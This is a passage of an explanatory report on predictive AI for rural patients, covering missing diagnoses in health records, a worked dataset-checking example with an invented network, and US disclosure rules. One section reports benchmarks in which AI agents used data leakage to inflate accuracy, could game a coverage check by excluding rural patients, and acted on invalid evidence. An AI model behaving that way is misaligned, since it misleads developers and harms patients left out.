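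The evidence that models perform worse in rural areas is also thin. Two studies compared rural and urban performance directly. They did not always find a difference, but the statistically significant differences favoured urban patients. Two others compared rural results with figures published elsewhere, found significant differences and called for models designed for particular regions and populations.

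The review may understate how much testing has been done. Brown and Davis included only work whose researchers described the setting as rural, so they would have missed a national study that included rural patients without saying so. They would also have missed tests that a hospital or vendor never published. Good evidence is also lacking outside rural hospitals. KFF Health News cites a report in which ARISE, a group led by Stanford and Harvard researchers, calls health AI tools in general "poorly evaluated" and says that few studies track what happens to patients.

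### Where the training data come from

Qian Huang, a rural health researcher at East Tennessee State University, told KFF Health News that developers usually train health AI on data from urban patients and test it at large academic hospitals. The rural share of the data is hard to measure, partly because large research datasets often don't record whether a patient lives in a rural area. Brown and Davis note that All of Us and eICU, a public database of intensive care records, contain only proxies for rurality, such as the first three digits of a site's postal code or the size of the hospital. A three-digit postal area can include both a city and the farms around it. Developers who use these data may be unable to tell how many of the patients are rural or whether a model works for them.

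Research from other countries fills little of the gap. *Representation of Rural Older Adults in AI for Health Research*, a systematic review, covered 23 studies, 11 of them from China, and found that most relied heavily on urban data. Rural China and the rural United States have such different health systems that the habits that lead to missing tests in one may have little bearing on the other.

Adding rural records would help a model learn patterns that are rare in cities, such as patients arriving late at hospital after a long drive, but it would not supply diagnoses that clinicians never made.

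Detecting those gaps requires data from outside ordinary care, such as health surveys and death records, and some federal data may be getting harder to obtain. Salahi (2026) reports this problem for rural health in *Rural health data are complicated. And they're getting harder to find*. A headline in Becker's Hospital Review's *How rural hospitals use AI to boost care access* (2026) refers to a study that found 46% of CDC surveillance databases paused in 2025. That figure covers CDC databases in general, so it does not measure the loss of rural data, and a paused database may still hold useful records from earlier years. The loss would matter most for a state comparing a model's predictions with recent illness in people who seldom see a doctor.

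### How rural hospitals use and test predictive AI

Many rural hospitals were using predictive AI before the federal money arrived. Cruikshank, Whitacre and Davis compared rural and urban hospitals in an October 2026 paper listed in Rural Health Information Hub's *Rural Health Resources by Topic*. Their data come from the American Hospital Association's 2023 technology survey, two years before Congress created the program. KGOU's *AI use is growing in healthcare* (2026) reported the findings while the paper was under review. Of 1,018 rural hospitals, 51% used predictive AI, compared with 81% of 1,301 urban ones.

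Rural hospitals were less likely than urban ones to use AI for treatment recommendations or other clinical decisions, about equally likely to use it for billing, and more likely to use it to identify high-risk outpatients for follow-up. Whitacre attributed this last difference to the importance of outpatient care to rural hospitals' income. Outpatient predictions often depend on a patient's history of visits, tests and diagnoses, whereas models for inpatients can use measurements that staff take every few hours. Rural hospitals therefore seem to favour a use of AI in which missing care can do particular harm.

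More recent figures show that most hospitals use AI, but some small hospitals still lag behind. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports from the 2025 survey that 81% of hospitals used some form of AI. The paper's text gives the share using predictive AI as 66%, but its table gives 69%. The table is probably right, because the text also describes the share as "over two-thirds" and uses 66% for hospitals with both predictive and generative AI.

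With other hospital characteristics held constant, critical access hospitals, a federal category of small and mostly remote hospitals, were 8.2 percentage points less likely than others to use predictive AI but about as likely to use generative AI. System membership and EHR vendor mattered more in the same comparison. Hospitals that belonged to a larger system were 24.4 points more likely to use predictive AI than independent ones, and hospitals with an Epic EHR were 21.0 points more likely than those with another vendor's. A small hospital's access to prediction models may depend more on its owner and its software than on its location.

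Those two also affect who chooses the model. KGOU reports that rural hospitals were almost twice as likely to use models from their EHR developer as to build their own or hire another company. Some have even less control. In the American Hospital Association's *Closing the Digital Divide*, a Microsoft-sponsored discussion among hospital leaders, the medical staff president of Grande Ronde Hospital in Oregon said the hospital gets its EHR from a larger institution, which sometimes introduces tools without a process for the hospital to comment.

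The hospitals that depend most on outside models may be the least able to test them. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* reports that local evaluation was more common at hospitals that built their own models, had high operating margins or belonged to a health system. An independent rural hospital with a low operating margin and a vendor's model has none of these characteristics.

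Even with skilled staff, a small hospital has too few patients to measure a model's performance precisely. In Anzalone and colleagues' data for 2008 to 2023, the median rural hospital had 43 beds and the median urban hospital had 228. Suppose a small hospital discharges 900 patients a year and 90 return within a month. If its readmission model flagged 54 of the 90, sensitivity would be 60%, with a 95% interval of about 50% to 70%. After a year, the hospital still could not tell whether the model finds half of these patients or more than two thirds. The chief executive of Schneck Medical Center in Indiana said in the same discussion that its staff must revalidate every AI tool annually. At a hospital with 90 readmissions a year, an annual check could detect a serious failure but not a modest decline.

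Pooling ten such hospitals would give 900 cases and narrow the interval to about 57% to 63%. According to KFF Health News, several states plan to use their federal money for groups that help rural organizations choose, vet or monitor AI. Such a group could collect the results. It would need to report them for each hospital as well as in total, since a good average could hide a hospital where the model fails.

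### The case for adopting AI now

Federal health officials see AI as a way to provide care where there are too few clinicians. Mehmet Oz, who leads CMS, has said that AI-based avatars are the best way to help some communities get mental health care. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told senators that AI nurses could serve rural patients. KFF Health News contrasts these claims with several reports that found little evidence that AI improves rural patients' health or access to care.

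Hospital staff tend to make a more modest case, based on tools they already use. Phillip Mues, who oversees technology at a hospital and clinic in Valentine, Nebraska, said surveys of clinicians before and after AI scribes were introduced showed less burnout. He doubts AI could save enough money to rescue a hospital at risk of closing. At Newman Memorial, a critical access hospital in Oklahoma, some specialists visit only a couple of times a month. Chief executive Tom Vasko told KGOU that the hospital's scribe lets clinicians see more patients, though the hospital has not measured the difference.

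Whitacre argues that waiting is also risky, because hospitals that adopt AI late will probably lose out. He wants a federal program like the one that set aside $27 billion in 2009 to spread EHRs, with support for evaluating AI as well as buying it.

These arguments are stronger for scribes than for risk prediction. A clinician who was in the room can read a scribe's note and correct it, although Grande Ronde's medical staff president worries that some clinicians sign the notes unchanged. When a risk model wrongly rates Ruth as low risk, there is no note to correct. Nobody calls her, and her record continues to show no diabetes.

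Scribes could also affect prediction indirectly. Richwine and colleagues found that 73% of hospitals used AI to document visits and 45% used it to suggest billing codes. If these tools lead clinicians to record more diagnoses per visit, patients who come often will look sicker in the data, while the records of people who stay away will not change. A model that relies on diagnosis counts could then direct even more attention to people who already get care.

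### Rural validation and rural proofing

Critics worry that rural patients will bear the risk of unproven tools. Researcher Carrie Henning-Smith told Michigan Public (2026) that she did not want rural populations treated as "guinea pigs". Jordan Everson of Georgetown University, a former federal health technology official who worked on the 2025 survey analysis, sees a high risk that rural organizations will sign contracts they regret.

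*Artificial intelligence in rural health care*, a National Rural Health Association policy paper (Huang, Williams and Helle, 2025), recommends federal incentives for vendors to validate AI in rural and low-resource populations. It also recommends that states require independent validation, including of "rural applicability", for any AI tool that Medicaid pays for. Under its proposals, developers would get access to national training datasets that include rural patients, and funding for AI in use would depend on evidence that it works.

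This would address the shortage of external validation that Brown and Davis found. But its value depends on the outcome validators choose, because recorded diagnoses would omit the cases that clinics missed. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Rural Spine Care*, a 2026 review, recommends more specifically that rural validation include a model's performance on incomplete or fragmented EHRs. That would show whether predictions get worse as a patient's history becomes less complete, but validators would still need a reliable outcome to compare the predictions with.

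A proposal for Kansas comes closer to the problem of missing care. The Federation of American Scientists' *Making Rural Communities Visible in Artificial Intelligence Through Rural Proofing in Kansas* defines rural proofing as a systematic check of whether policies, tools and investments suit rural conditions. State health and social service agencies would carry out this check before they buy, renew or expand a high-impact AI system. They would examine four things:

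- whether the tool works reliably in rural settings
- whether there are enough rural data to validate it
- whether it mistakes lower use of services for lower need
- whether it adds burdens in places with few staff, poor internet or little transport

Vendors would have to explain how their tools perform in rural areas and disclose known limits in the data. The memo also calls for rural communities to have real influence over decisions about AI, beyond being asked for their views.

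Australian figures show why the third check matters. *Exploring plausible futures for artificial intelligence in rural healthcare* reports that people see a general practitioner an average of 3.3 times a year in very remote communities, compared with 6.3 times in metropolitan areas. Yet the death rate in very remote areas is 1.5 times the national average. A model that used these visits to measure need would rate need in very remote communities at about half that in metropolitan areas.

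The Kansas memo overstates the evidence when it cites the 2025 scoping review to show that models underperform in rural settings. The review found only two studies that directly compared rural and urban performance. Even without that claim, a state that does not know whether a tool works in its rural counties has enough reason to check.

A more serious objection is that rural hospitals lack the time and staff for reviews. Grande Ronde's medical staff president warned that slow approval encourages "shadow AI", tools clinicians use without the hospital's knowledge. The Kansas proposal limits the burden by giving state agencies the main task of review and requiring it only for high-impact systems. Under such a rule, an AI scribe might need only a check of its notes and privacy protections. A tool like North Dakota's, which could influence whom a clinic contacts, would need a check against illness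 among people who rarely visit. The federal program could pay for that check. Laura Kreofsky of Microsoft said in the American Hospital Association discussion that the program's money has given rural organizations unusual influence over vendors. They could use that influence to demand rural test results before signing a contract.

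## How to check a dataset for access-related gaps before building on it

A developer who checks for access-related gaps before training a model can still easily change the data, the target or the plan. The seven steps below extend a shorter procedure from a study of Australian records. *Assessing the suitability of general practice electronic health records* examined those records before a model of knee replacement surgery was built. The researchers counted missing and implausible values, checked recorded operations and deaths against national registries, and assessed how far the data could be generalised to patients elsewhere.

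This section illustrates each step with an invented health network that has a city hospital and several rural clinics. The network wants to predict which adults without diagnosed diabetes will have type 2 diabetes two years later, so that nurses can call those at highest risk. Its dataset covers 10,000 patients, 2,000 of them rural.

### 1. Compare the data with the people the model will serve

A dataset can be complete for everyone in it and still leave out people who seldom see a doctor. The developer should therefore write down who will get predictions, then compare that population with the patients who remain after each stage of selection.

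*Biases in Race and Ethnicity Introduced by Filtering Electronic Health Records* (Acitores Cortina, Fatapour and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 common filters, such as requiring at least one outpatient visit, on four databases with about 12 million patients. At Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles, 16 of the 19 filters removed significantly more Black patients than white patients. The researchers recommend reporting the size of each group before and after filtering. They did not compare rural and urban patients, but a filter that requires visits will remove people who get little care.

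Such filters also favour sicker patients. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) studied 10,000 patients who had anaesthetics at a big-city medical centre and its affiliated hospitals, and found that those with life-threatening disease had laboratory results on five times as many days as healthy patients. The rural patients a filter keeps may therefore be sicker than those it removes.

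The invented network plans to use its model for every adult in its area, 30% of whom are rural. Its EHR holds 12,500 adults without diagnosed diabetes, and 3,500 of them (28%) are rural. The analyst then excludes patients with fewer than two visits in a year. This filter keeps 8,000 of the 9,000 urban patients (89%) but only 2,000 of the 3,500 rural ones (57%), so the rural share falls to 20%. Because the filter causes most of the shortfall from 30%, the analyst saves a list of the 1,500 rural patients it removed.

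### 2. Tabulate the gaps by place and access

An overall percentage of missing values does not show which patients have missing data or why. Gurupur and colleagues cite consensus guidance that any remedy should include an explanation of why the data are missing and which groups the gaps affect. For rural data, the useful breakdowns of missingness are by rurality, travel time, site, insurance and reliance on the emergency department.

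Travel time should have its own row because rural patients differ so much from one another. *Data-driven insights into interhospital care fragmentation* found that distance was one of the strongest risk factors for having care split between hospitals in Ontario. The analyst will usually have to calculate travel time from addresses. Transport problems are often missing from the record, and Anzalone and colleagues found that rural hospitals were 14.5 percentage points less likely than urban ones to collect data on social needs.

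In the invented dataset, 30% of urban patients and 55% of rural patients have no blood sugar result.

| Rural patients, by | No result, better access | No result, worse access |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time to a laboratory (under 30 minutes, or longer) | 45% of 1,200 | 70% of 800 |
| Clinic's blood tests (daily, or twice a week) | 38% of 900 | 69% of 1,100 |
| Insurance (insured, or uninsured) | 51% of 1,700 | 75% of 300 |
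| ED reliance (up to 0.33, or higher) | 47% of 1,500 | 80% of 500 |

These groups overlap, so the analyst should also check them in combination. Suppose that, among patients of the clinics with daily tests, those who live far away are missing results only slightly more often than those who live nearby. Clinic schedules would then explain most of the overall gap between distant and nearby patients. That would be fairly good news, because imputation is safer when schedules cause the missing results than when illness does.

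### 3. Estimate how much of each patient's care the record captures

A table of blanks can't count visits to other health systems. Researchers call the share of a patient's care that one EHR contains its continuity, and they usually measure it by linking the EHR to insurance claims. Joshua Lin, Sebastian Schneeweiss and their colleagues in Boston developed the standard measure, the mean proportion of encounters captured:

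capture = ½ × (outpatient visits in EHR / outpatient visits in claims + inpatient stays in EHR / inpatient stays in claims)

If the EHR contains 4 of a patient's 10 outpatient visits and 1 of their 2 hospital stays, the patient's capture is the average of 40% and 50%, or 45%.

Typical values are much lower. *External Validation of an Algorithm to Identify Patients with High Data-Completeness* (Lin, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2020) reports averages of 27% for Medicare patients in a Massachusetts system and 26% for those in a North Carolina one. *Develop and validate a fair machine learning model to identify patients* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the formula to score patients who had only one type of care on that type alone. It reports averages of 20% for Florida patients on Medicaid and 31% for commercially insured patients in Louisiana. Once capture reached about 30%, the EHR alone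 gave roughly the same picture of 42 common conditions and medicines as the EHR and claims together, by a conventional statistical limit.

Predictions can be much less accurate when the EHR captures little of a patient's care. In a seminar, *Data leakage due to care provided outside of the study*, Lin (2022) reported how well a score based on patients' diagnoses predicted death within a year. For the quarter of patients with the lowest predicted continuity, the AUC was 0.562 using diagnoses from the EHR alone and 0.806 with claims added. For the quarter with the highest, it was 0.838 and 0.866. Each comparison uses the same patients, so the difference is due to the records missing from the EHR.

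A developer without claims data can estimate continuity from signs of routine care. In the formula Lin presented, a patient starts at −0.010 and gains 0.087 for seeing the same clinician three times, 0.102 for a flu vaccination, and so on. A patient with both of these, plus a general check-up and several visits, diagnoses, medicines and routine measurements, scores about 0.59. Ruth, the invented patient with undiagnosed diabetes, has one visit, one diagnosis and one prescription in her clinic's EHR, and scores 0.06. The formula comes from people aged 65 and over, so it is only a rough guide for Ruth, who is 58. It is also unsettled how emergency care should count, since an ED visit raises the score in this version but lowers it in the update, *Advancing an Algorithm for the Identification of Patients with High Data-Continuity* (2022), which includes more measures of how often people use care.

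A simpler method is to select patients who are likely to get most of their care in one system. Tong, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Using a Constraint-Based Method to Identify Chronic Disease Patients*, selected people who had a primary care physician in the University of Washington's health system and lived within 8 km of one of its hospitals. Among adults with type 2 diabetes, the system handled 71% of the selected patients' hospital visits over the next year, compared with 37% for all patients. But only 14% of the patients met the criteria. An 8 km limit would exclude most people served by a rural hospital, and the researchers expect a rural system to need a longer distance. For systems without data on outside visits, they suggest asking some patients where else they get care.

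All these methods can miss people who need care but don't get it, which matters in rural areas. Capture is a share of the care a person received, so it can be high for someone who received very little. A person with no claims has no score, and Lee, Tang and colleagues left such people out. They acknowledge that their model cannot reliably distinguish patients who go elsewhere from healthy people who need little care. It also can't identify ill people who get no care anywhere. *From Manual Search to Artificial Intelligence* found a similar limit with missing prescriptions, which could mean either no treatment or poor documentation, and concluded that only outside prescribing data could distinguish the two.

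The invented network links its EHR to claims and finds an average capture of 35% for both urban and rural patients. The claims also show 5.1 visits a year for urban patients and 2.4 for rural patients, a difference that capture alone would miss. This difference points more to care that rural patients never received than to care they received elsewhere. The 300 uninsured rural patients have no claims, so the analyst learns nothing about them from this step.

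### 4. Check diagnoses and labels against an outside source

An evaluation that takes its outcomes from an incomplete EHR can make a poor model look good. *The impact of electronic health record discontinuity on prediction modeling* (Kar, Bessette and colleagues, 2023) showed this in Medicare patients in two urban networks. Among patients with low continuity, the EHR contained only 21% to 28% of heart attacks, strokes and major bleeds. A model of heart attack and stroke had an AUC of 0.750 with outcomes from the EHR alone and 0.659 with outcomes from claims added. For deaths, which the EHR captured much better, the two AUCs were almost the same.

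Diagnoses can be even less complete. *Continuity and Completeness of Electronic Health Record Data* found that, among people taking diabetes tablets in a Taiwanese hospital database, only 3% had a type 2 diabetes diagnosis in the EHR in the six months before their first recorded prescription, compared with 68% in linked claims. Deaths also need checking. *Assessing the quality of electronic health record data* found that a large academic system's EHR contained nearly 70% of the deaths that Medicare recorded among its older patients with diabetes.

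The right outside source depends on the suspected gap. Insurance claims can reveal diagnoses made at another hospital, and patients' own reports can reveal them for people without insurance. Neither reveals a disease that no clinician has found. *A Conference (Missingness in Action) to Address Missingness in Data and AI* (Rose, Barber and colleagues, 2023) reports that one speaker at a Stanford conference suggested following what happens to untested patients over the next 30 days. This could work for a heart attack, which tends to bring people to hospital, but not for early diabetes.

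The invented network therefore uses both claims and new blood tests. At the end of the two years, it randomly selects 500 urban and 500 rural patients who still have no diagnosis and invites them to take a test at home. In each group, 400 accept. The tests find diabetes in 8 of the urban patients (2%) and 24 of the rural ones (6%). Applying these rates to everyone without a diagnosis adds about 148 urban and 114 rural cases.

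| People with diabetes after two years | Urban (8,000) | Rural (2,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed in the EHR | 480 (6.0%) | 80 (4.0%) |
| Diagnosed in the EHR or claims | 600 (7.5%) | 100 (5.0%) |
| Diagnosed, plus estimated undiagnosed | 748 (9.4%) | 214 (10.7%) |
| Share of estimated cases found in the EHR | 64% | 37% |

Including claims data raises both groups' figures by a quarter, but rural patients still look healthier. Only the blood tests show that rural patients have diabetes at least about as often as the other group.

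### 5. Refit the model without the suspect variables

Weight and blood pressure describe a patient's body, while the number of visits and diagnoses, and whether anyone ordered a test, mostly reflect how much contact the patient has had with clinicians.

To find out how much a model depends on that contact, the developer can refit the model without these variables and compare the results. *LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same technique for variables that would not be available when the model makes its prediction. The invented network also tries leaving out blood sugar results, because so many rural ones are missing. It uses cross-validation for all its predictions, so each patient's risk comes from a model trained on other people.

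| Version of the model | AUC, EHR diagnoses, all patients | AUC, blood tests, 400 rural patients | Average predicted rural risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All variables | 0.78 | 0.64 | 4.2% |
| Without blood sugar results | 0.75 | 0.63 | 4.4% |
| Without contact variables | 0.74 | 0.69 | 5.2% |

A developer who checked only the EHR diagnoses would choose the first version. The third performs best when checked against the blood tests, though with 24 rural cases the gain of 0.05 could easily be chance. The change in predicted risk is more informative. Without the contact variables, the average rural prediction rises by about a quarter, so the first version was treating short records as a sign of health. Leaving out blood sugar lowers accuracy and barely changes predicted rural risk, so the network keeps the blood sugar results and drops the contact variables. The average rural prediction is still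 less than half of the estimated 10.7%, because all three versions learned from the same incomplete diagnoses.

### 6. Vary the assumptions about what nobody measured

Some values will remain unknown after every check. A sensitivity analysis calculates how wrong the assumptions about them would have to be to change the decision. For an outcome, a simple version is

*p* = *t* × *q* + (1 − *t*) × *δ* × *q*,

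where *t* is the share of people with a result, *q* is the rate of disease among them, and *δ* is how many times as common the disease is among people without a result. The data can't provide *δ*, so the analyst tries a range.

In the invented network, 80% of the invited rural patients took the test, and 6% of those tested had diabetes. The patients who declined might be healthier or sicker than those tested.

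| *δ* for people who declined | Undiagnosed rate, *p* | Estimated rural cases | Share found in the EHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (none has diabetes) | 4.8% | 191 | 42% |
| 1 (same rate) | 6.0% | 214 | 37% |
| 3 (three times the rate) | 8.4% | 260 | 31% |

Even if nobody who declined the test has diabetes, the EHR is missing more than half of the rural cases. This conclusion is robust because most people took the test. Routine blood sugar results, by contrast, cover 45% of rural patients. If the network had relied on those results and 8% of the patients covered had diabetes, values of *δ* from 0.5 to 2 would give a rural rate anywhere between 5.8% and 12.4%, too wide a range to guide a decision.

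For missing predictors, the analyst can calculate the best and worst cases. Weavil and colleagues did this for a health score that counts how many of ten measures are unhealthy. If a patient has six results and three are unhealthy, the unhealthy share of those six is 0.5. Across all ten measures, the share would be 0.3 if the four missing results were all healthy and 0.7 if they were all unhealthy. If the patient would get a nurse's call at 0.7 but not at 0.3, the decision depends on the missing results, and the patient needs those tests more than a prediction.

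### 7. Report calibration and sensitivity for rural patients

The report should give separate results for rural patients, just as Bao and colleagues require separate results for each hospital. It should also include uncertainty intervals and state which source supplied the outcomes. These are the invented network's results for the model without contact variables.

| | Urban | Rural |
|---|---|---|
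| Predicted cases | 456 | 104 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio, EHR diagnoses | 1.05 | 0.77 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio, estimated true cases | 1.64 (1.42–1.86) | 2.06 (1.63–2.48) |
| Sensitivity, diagnosed cases | 420 of 600, 70% (66–74%) | 55 of 100, 55% (45–65%) |
| Sensitivity, undiagnosed cases found by testing | 4 of 8, 50% (22–78%) | 6 of 24, 25% (12–45%) |

Recalibrating to the EHR diagnoses would lower the rural predictions, which already total only about half the estimated true cases. The model also misses most of the undiagnosed rural patients, the people a call would help most. The intervals account for the size of the test sample but not for differences between people who took the test and those who declined, so the sensitivity analysis comes first.

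### Choosing a response

No response to these gaps is free, and several shift the cost to the patients whose data are missing.

| Response | When it fits | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Collect more data | An outside test or survey can find the missing cases | Money and delay, and some people will still be out of reach |
| Change the target | Another outcome is recorded equally well everywhere | The new outcome may matter less to patients or be too rare to predict |
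| Drop variables | The model relies on contact with care | Less accuracy where those variables are informative, and the labels stay wrong |
| Narrow the intended use | The model works for one group but not another | The excluded group gets no help unless something replaces the model |
| Send low-data patients to a clinician | Clinicians have time to see them | Longer waits where staff are already scarce |
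| Do not build | No trustworthy outcome exists | Current practice continues, with whatever bias it has |

Collecting data doesn't require testing every patient. *Overcoming data challenges through enriched validation and targeted sampling* proposes checking a chosen sample of records, which could focus the work on patients whose results would change the model most.

Researchers disagree most about dropping patients with incomplete records. Kar and colleagues favour building models only on patients with high continuity, and argue that nobody would want to apply biased results to other people. Lin found that patients with high and low continuity had similar illnesses in their claims, so he considers the loss of generality small. *Constructing Epidemiologic Cohorts from Electronic Health Record Data* is more cautious, because selecting for complete data tends to produce a less healthy sample.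 For rural patients, claims also can't show that two groups are equally ill if one rarely sees a doctor. A model trained on full records will still receive Ruth's nearly empty one when her clinic uses it.

Attempts to make the selection fairer can also exclude more patients with adequate records. The model that Lee, Tang and colleagues built to identify such records wrongly rejected 60% of the Hispanic patients who had them, compared with 35% of white patients. After a correction, the rates were 46% for Hispanic patients and 50% for white patients. In a separate correction for Black patients, the share wrongly rejected doubled from 25% to 50%. The groups became more equal largely because the model rejected more people with adequate records.

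Referring a patient to a clinician is reasonable because a doctor who meets the patient can ask about things missing from the record. Speakers at the Stanford conference recommended relying on medical judgment when the data are too sparse. But in a county without a primary care physician, a referral may only put the patient on another waiting list.

Excluding patients from a model can do more harm than giving them flawed predictions. The invented network's model would flag about 28 of the estimated 114 rural people with undiagnosed diabetes. If the network limited the model to urban patients and did nothing else, it would find none of them.

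The network decides to use the model only to set the order of calls to urban patients. In rural areas, it offers a blood test to everyone without a recent result, up to 2,600 people, including the 1,500 its filter removed. If 6% of them have undiagnosed diabetes, the tests will find about 156 cases, or one for every 17 tests. Testing costs more than running a model, but it does not depend on the missing records, and the results can serve as labels if the network tries again to model rural patients.

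### Whether AI agents notice the gaps

Developers increasingly give this kind of work to AI agents, which choose the variables, fit the model and write the report. LeakBench tests whether these agents follow good practice when they build models that predict death in hospital. Some of the available variables, such as the total length of stay, are unknown at admission but make the model look more accurate. GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek Flash each used such variables in all ten runs without a rule against it, and in none of the ten runs where the instructions limited them to information available at admission. A Claude Fable 5.1 run avoided them in both conditions.

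The benchmark does not test for access-related gaps, so an agent could ignore them and still pass its checks. The outcome is death in hospital, which leaves out people who died at home. One check looks for patients with diagnosis codes absent from the training data, but a patient with hardly any codes would seldom trigger it. An agent can also earn credit on this check by stating a policy of declining to predict for such patients, provided the model still covers at least 80% of all patients. In the invented dataset, a model could decline to predict for all 2,000 rural patients and still cover exactly 80%.

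Agents may also report results that they should have withheld. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which covers general data analysis rather than medicine, experts reviewed agents' reports at points where the evidence was invalid and the agent should have stopped. The agents acted on that evidence in their reports 47% of the time (95% interval 31% to 61%). The sample had only 40 such decisions.

AI does better at finding faults in a finished model. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model could only send invented patients to a prediction model and read the predicted risks. It found planted flaws in 96% of blinded runs. However, it also listed about ten problems per run, most of which failed the researchers' checks, and a purpose-written script found the planted flaws about as well. An auditor of this kind could compare two patients who differ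 only in their number of visits and discover that a short record lowers the predicted risk. It would still miss the absence of 134 of the network's 214 rural cases from the EHR, because the model's answers do not depend on those cases.

None of these three studies tested whether an agent notices or discloses that rural patients lack diagnoses. The LeakBench results suggest that explicit instructions would help. A developer could require the agent to produce the tables by travel time and site, and to stop if it has no outside source for the label, though someone would still have to arrange the blood tests.

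## Recording the gaps: reporting standards and legal duties

The invented network's EHR contains only 37% of the estimated diabetes cases among its rural patients, and a hospital that later buys or copies the model will not know this unless somebody writes it down. Voluntary reporting standards set out what researchers should publish about a model, and US and EU laws require developers to record some information or share it with customers. None of these standards or laws specifically requires separate results for rural patients.

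### Reporting standards for models and datasets

The TRIPOD+AI statement (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is a 27-item checklist for papers that develop or test a clinical prediction model. These items matter most for access-related gaps:

| Item | What researchers should report |
|---|---|
| 3c | Known health inequalities between sociodemographic groups |
| 5a | The sources of the data and how representative they are |
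| 6a | The study setting, including the number and location of centres |
| 8a | How they defined and assessed the outcome, and whether the method was consistent across groups |
| 11 | How they handled missing data, and their reasons for omitting any |
| 20b | Participants' characteristics and the amount of missing data, with differences between key groups |
| 23a | Performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups |
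| 27a | How users should handle poor or unavailable input data |

No item mentions rurality. Item 6a covers the hospitals' locations but not where patients live, and researchers decide for themselves which subgroups are "key".

A paper could also follow the checklist and still leave out the main problem. Under item 8a, the invented network could truthfully report a consistent method because it used the same diagnosis codes for everyone, even though some patients were less likely than others to get a diagnosis.

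PROBAST+AI (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for judging finished studies. It has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it. The original 2019 version included questions on whether researchers determined the outcome in a similar way for all participants (3.4) and whether they handled missing data appropriately (4.4). The new version covers both points but does not single out rural patients. A reviewer could mark the network's study down for its missing rural diagnoses, but would probably not know about them from the published paper alone.

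Of the 29 STANDING Together recommendations (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024), 18 are for people who document datasets and 11 are for people who use them. They call for documenting who is in the data, who is absent and how the data may be biased, and for users to check performance in groups at risk of harm. The choice of groups depends on the context, so a developer can include rural patients but could also overlook them.

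### Source attributes in certified records

The US Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a certification program for EHR software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software for some Medicare programs. Since January 2025, certified software has had to include "source attributes" for each predictive tool that its developer supplies. These are plain-language descriptions of who built the tool, which patients it is for, what data it was trained on and how well it performs.

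The regulation, printed in full in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024), lists 31 attributes for predictive tools. Six could reveal something about access-related gaps.

| Source attribute | What it could reveal | Can the developer mark it unavailable? |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion and exclusion criteria for the training data | A filter that removed people with few visits | No |
| Demographic representativeness of the training data | Little, because rural residence is not a listed characteristic | No |
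| Relevance of the training data to the intended setting | Training only in city hospitals | No |
| Known risks, limitations and inappropriate settings | Poor results in clinics with limited testing | No |
| Validity in data from another source | Results from a rural hospital | Yes |
| Validity in local data | Results for the customer's own patients | Yes |

A developer can mark 11 of the 31 attributes as unavailable, including every one about external validation. A rural hospital could therefore receive a record that meets the requirement but has no results from outside the place where the developer built the model.

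No attribute specifically covers the amount of missing data. Developers must describe representativeness using nine characteristics, such as race, sex and date of birth. The closest to rurality is "social determinants of health", which could include transport problems. But Anzalone and colleagues found rural hospitals were less likely than urban ones to collect data on social needs, so this characteristic may be missing for rural patients.

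The requirement also depends on who supplies the tool. According to ONC's *Decision support interventions*, a certified developer does not have to fill in attributes for another company's tool that it does not supply, even if the tool's results appear in the developer's software. A hospital that connected a start-up's diabetes model to its EHR might therefore get no source attributes. But the certified software must let authorized users add their own attributes. The invented network could have used this feature to record the share of rural cases its EHR contains.

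### The repeal of source attributes

These requirements end on December 28, 2026, when a rule known as HTI-5 takes effect. ONC proposed removing them in December 2025 and released the final rule in October 2026. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report by Congress's audit office, confirms the effective date. The rule also removes developers' duty to analyse and reduce the risks of their predictive tools, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026).

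The National Rural Health Association's (NRHA) *Health IT & Technology* lists a February 2026 comment on the proposal. In a separate letter that month about AI in clinical care, NRHA (2026) asked the health department for stronger requirements. It wanted enforceable transparency rules and mandatory validation that represents rural patients, both for AI that counts as a medical device and for decision tools that do not.

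### Whether disclosure is worth the cost

ONC (2025) argued against source attributes in its proposal, noting that software developers had reported that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the information during care. ONC found no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed an attribute. It also found no evidence that the attributes had led hospitals to remove weak algorithms or test them on local data. ONC had previously estimated that its transparency policy could save up to $3 billion over ten years through better sepsis models alone, but it concluded that the expected benefits were not appearing.

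ONC had no good evidence that the records helped patients, but it also had little chance to find any. The records had existed for less than a year when ONC published the proposal, and the regulation did not require hospitals to publish how often anyone opened them. Elsewhere in the proposal, ONC cited developers' published test results to show that clinicians routinely used a different feature, but those results were for 2024, before source attributes came into use.

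Low use by clinicians may also be the wrong measure. The regulation required access only for "a limited set of identified users", so a hospital could restrict the records to a few staff. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a large majority of public comments opposed the removal, and some argued that the main readers are the teams that buy, approve and monitor software. A committee might read a record only once, before a purchase, but that reading could matter more than hundreds of clinicians glancing at it during visits.

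Developers also objected that the rule was unfair because it applied to certified EHR companies but not to many other technology companies selling similar tools. This was inconsistent, though extending the rule to those other companies would also have fixed the problem. ONC said its legal authority limited how far it could treat similar technologies alike.

The cost of the disclosures alone is unclear. The government expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion, or about $108 million a year, but that estimate covers the whole rule, which removes 14 of the program's 60 certification criteria and revises seven others. In the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC also expects lower barriers to entry to increase competition and give hospitals more choice. Small developers could benefit most, since writing a record costs about the same for a tool with ten customers as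 for one with a thousand.

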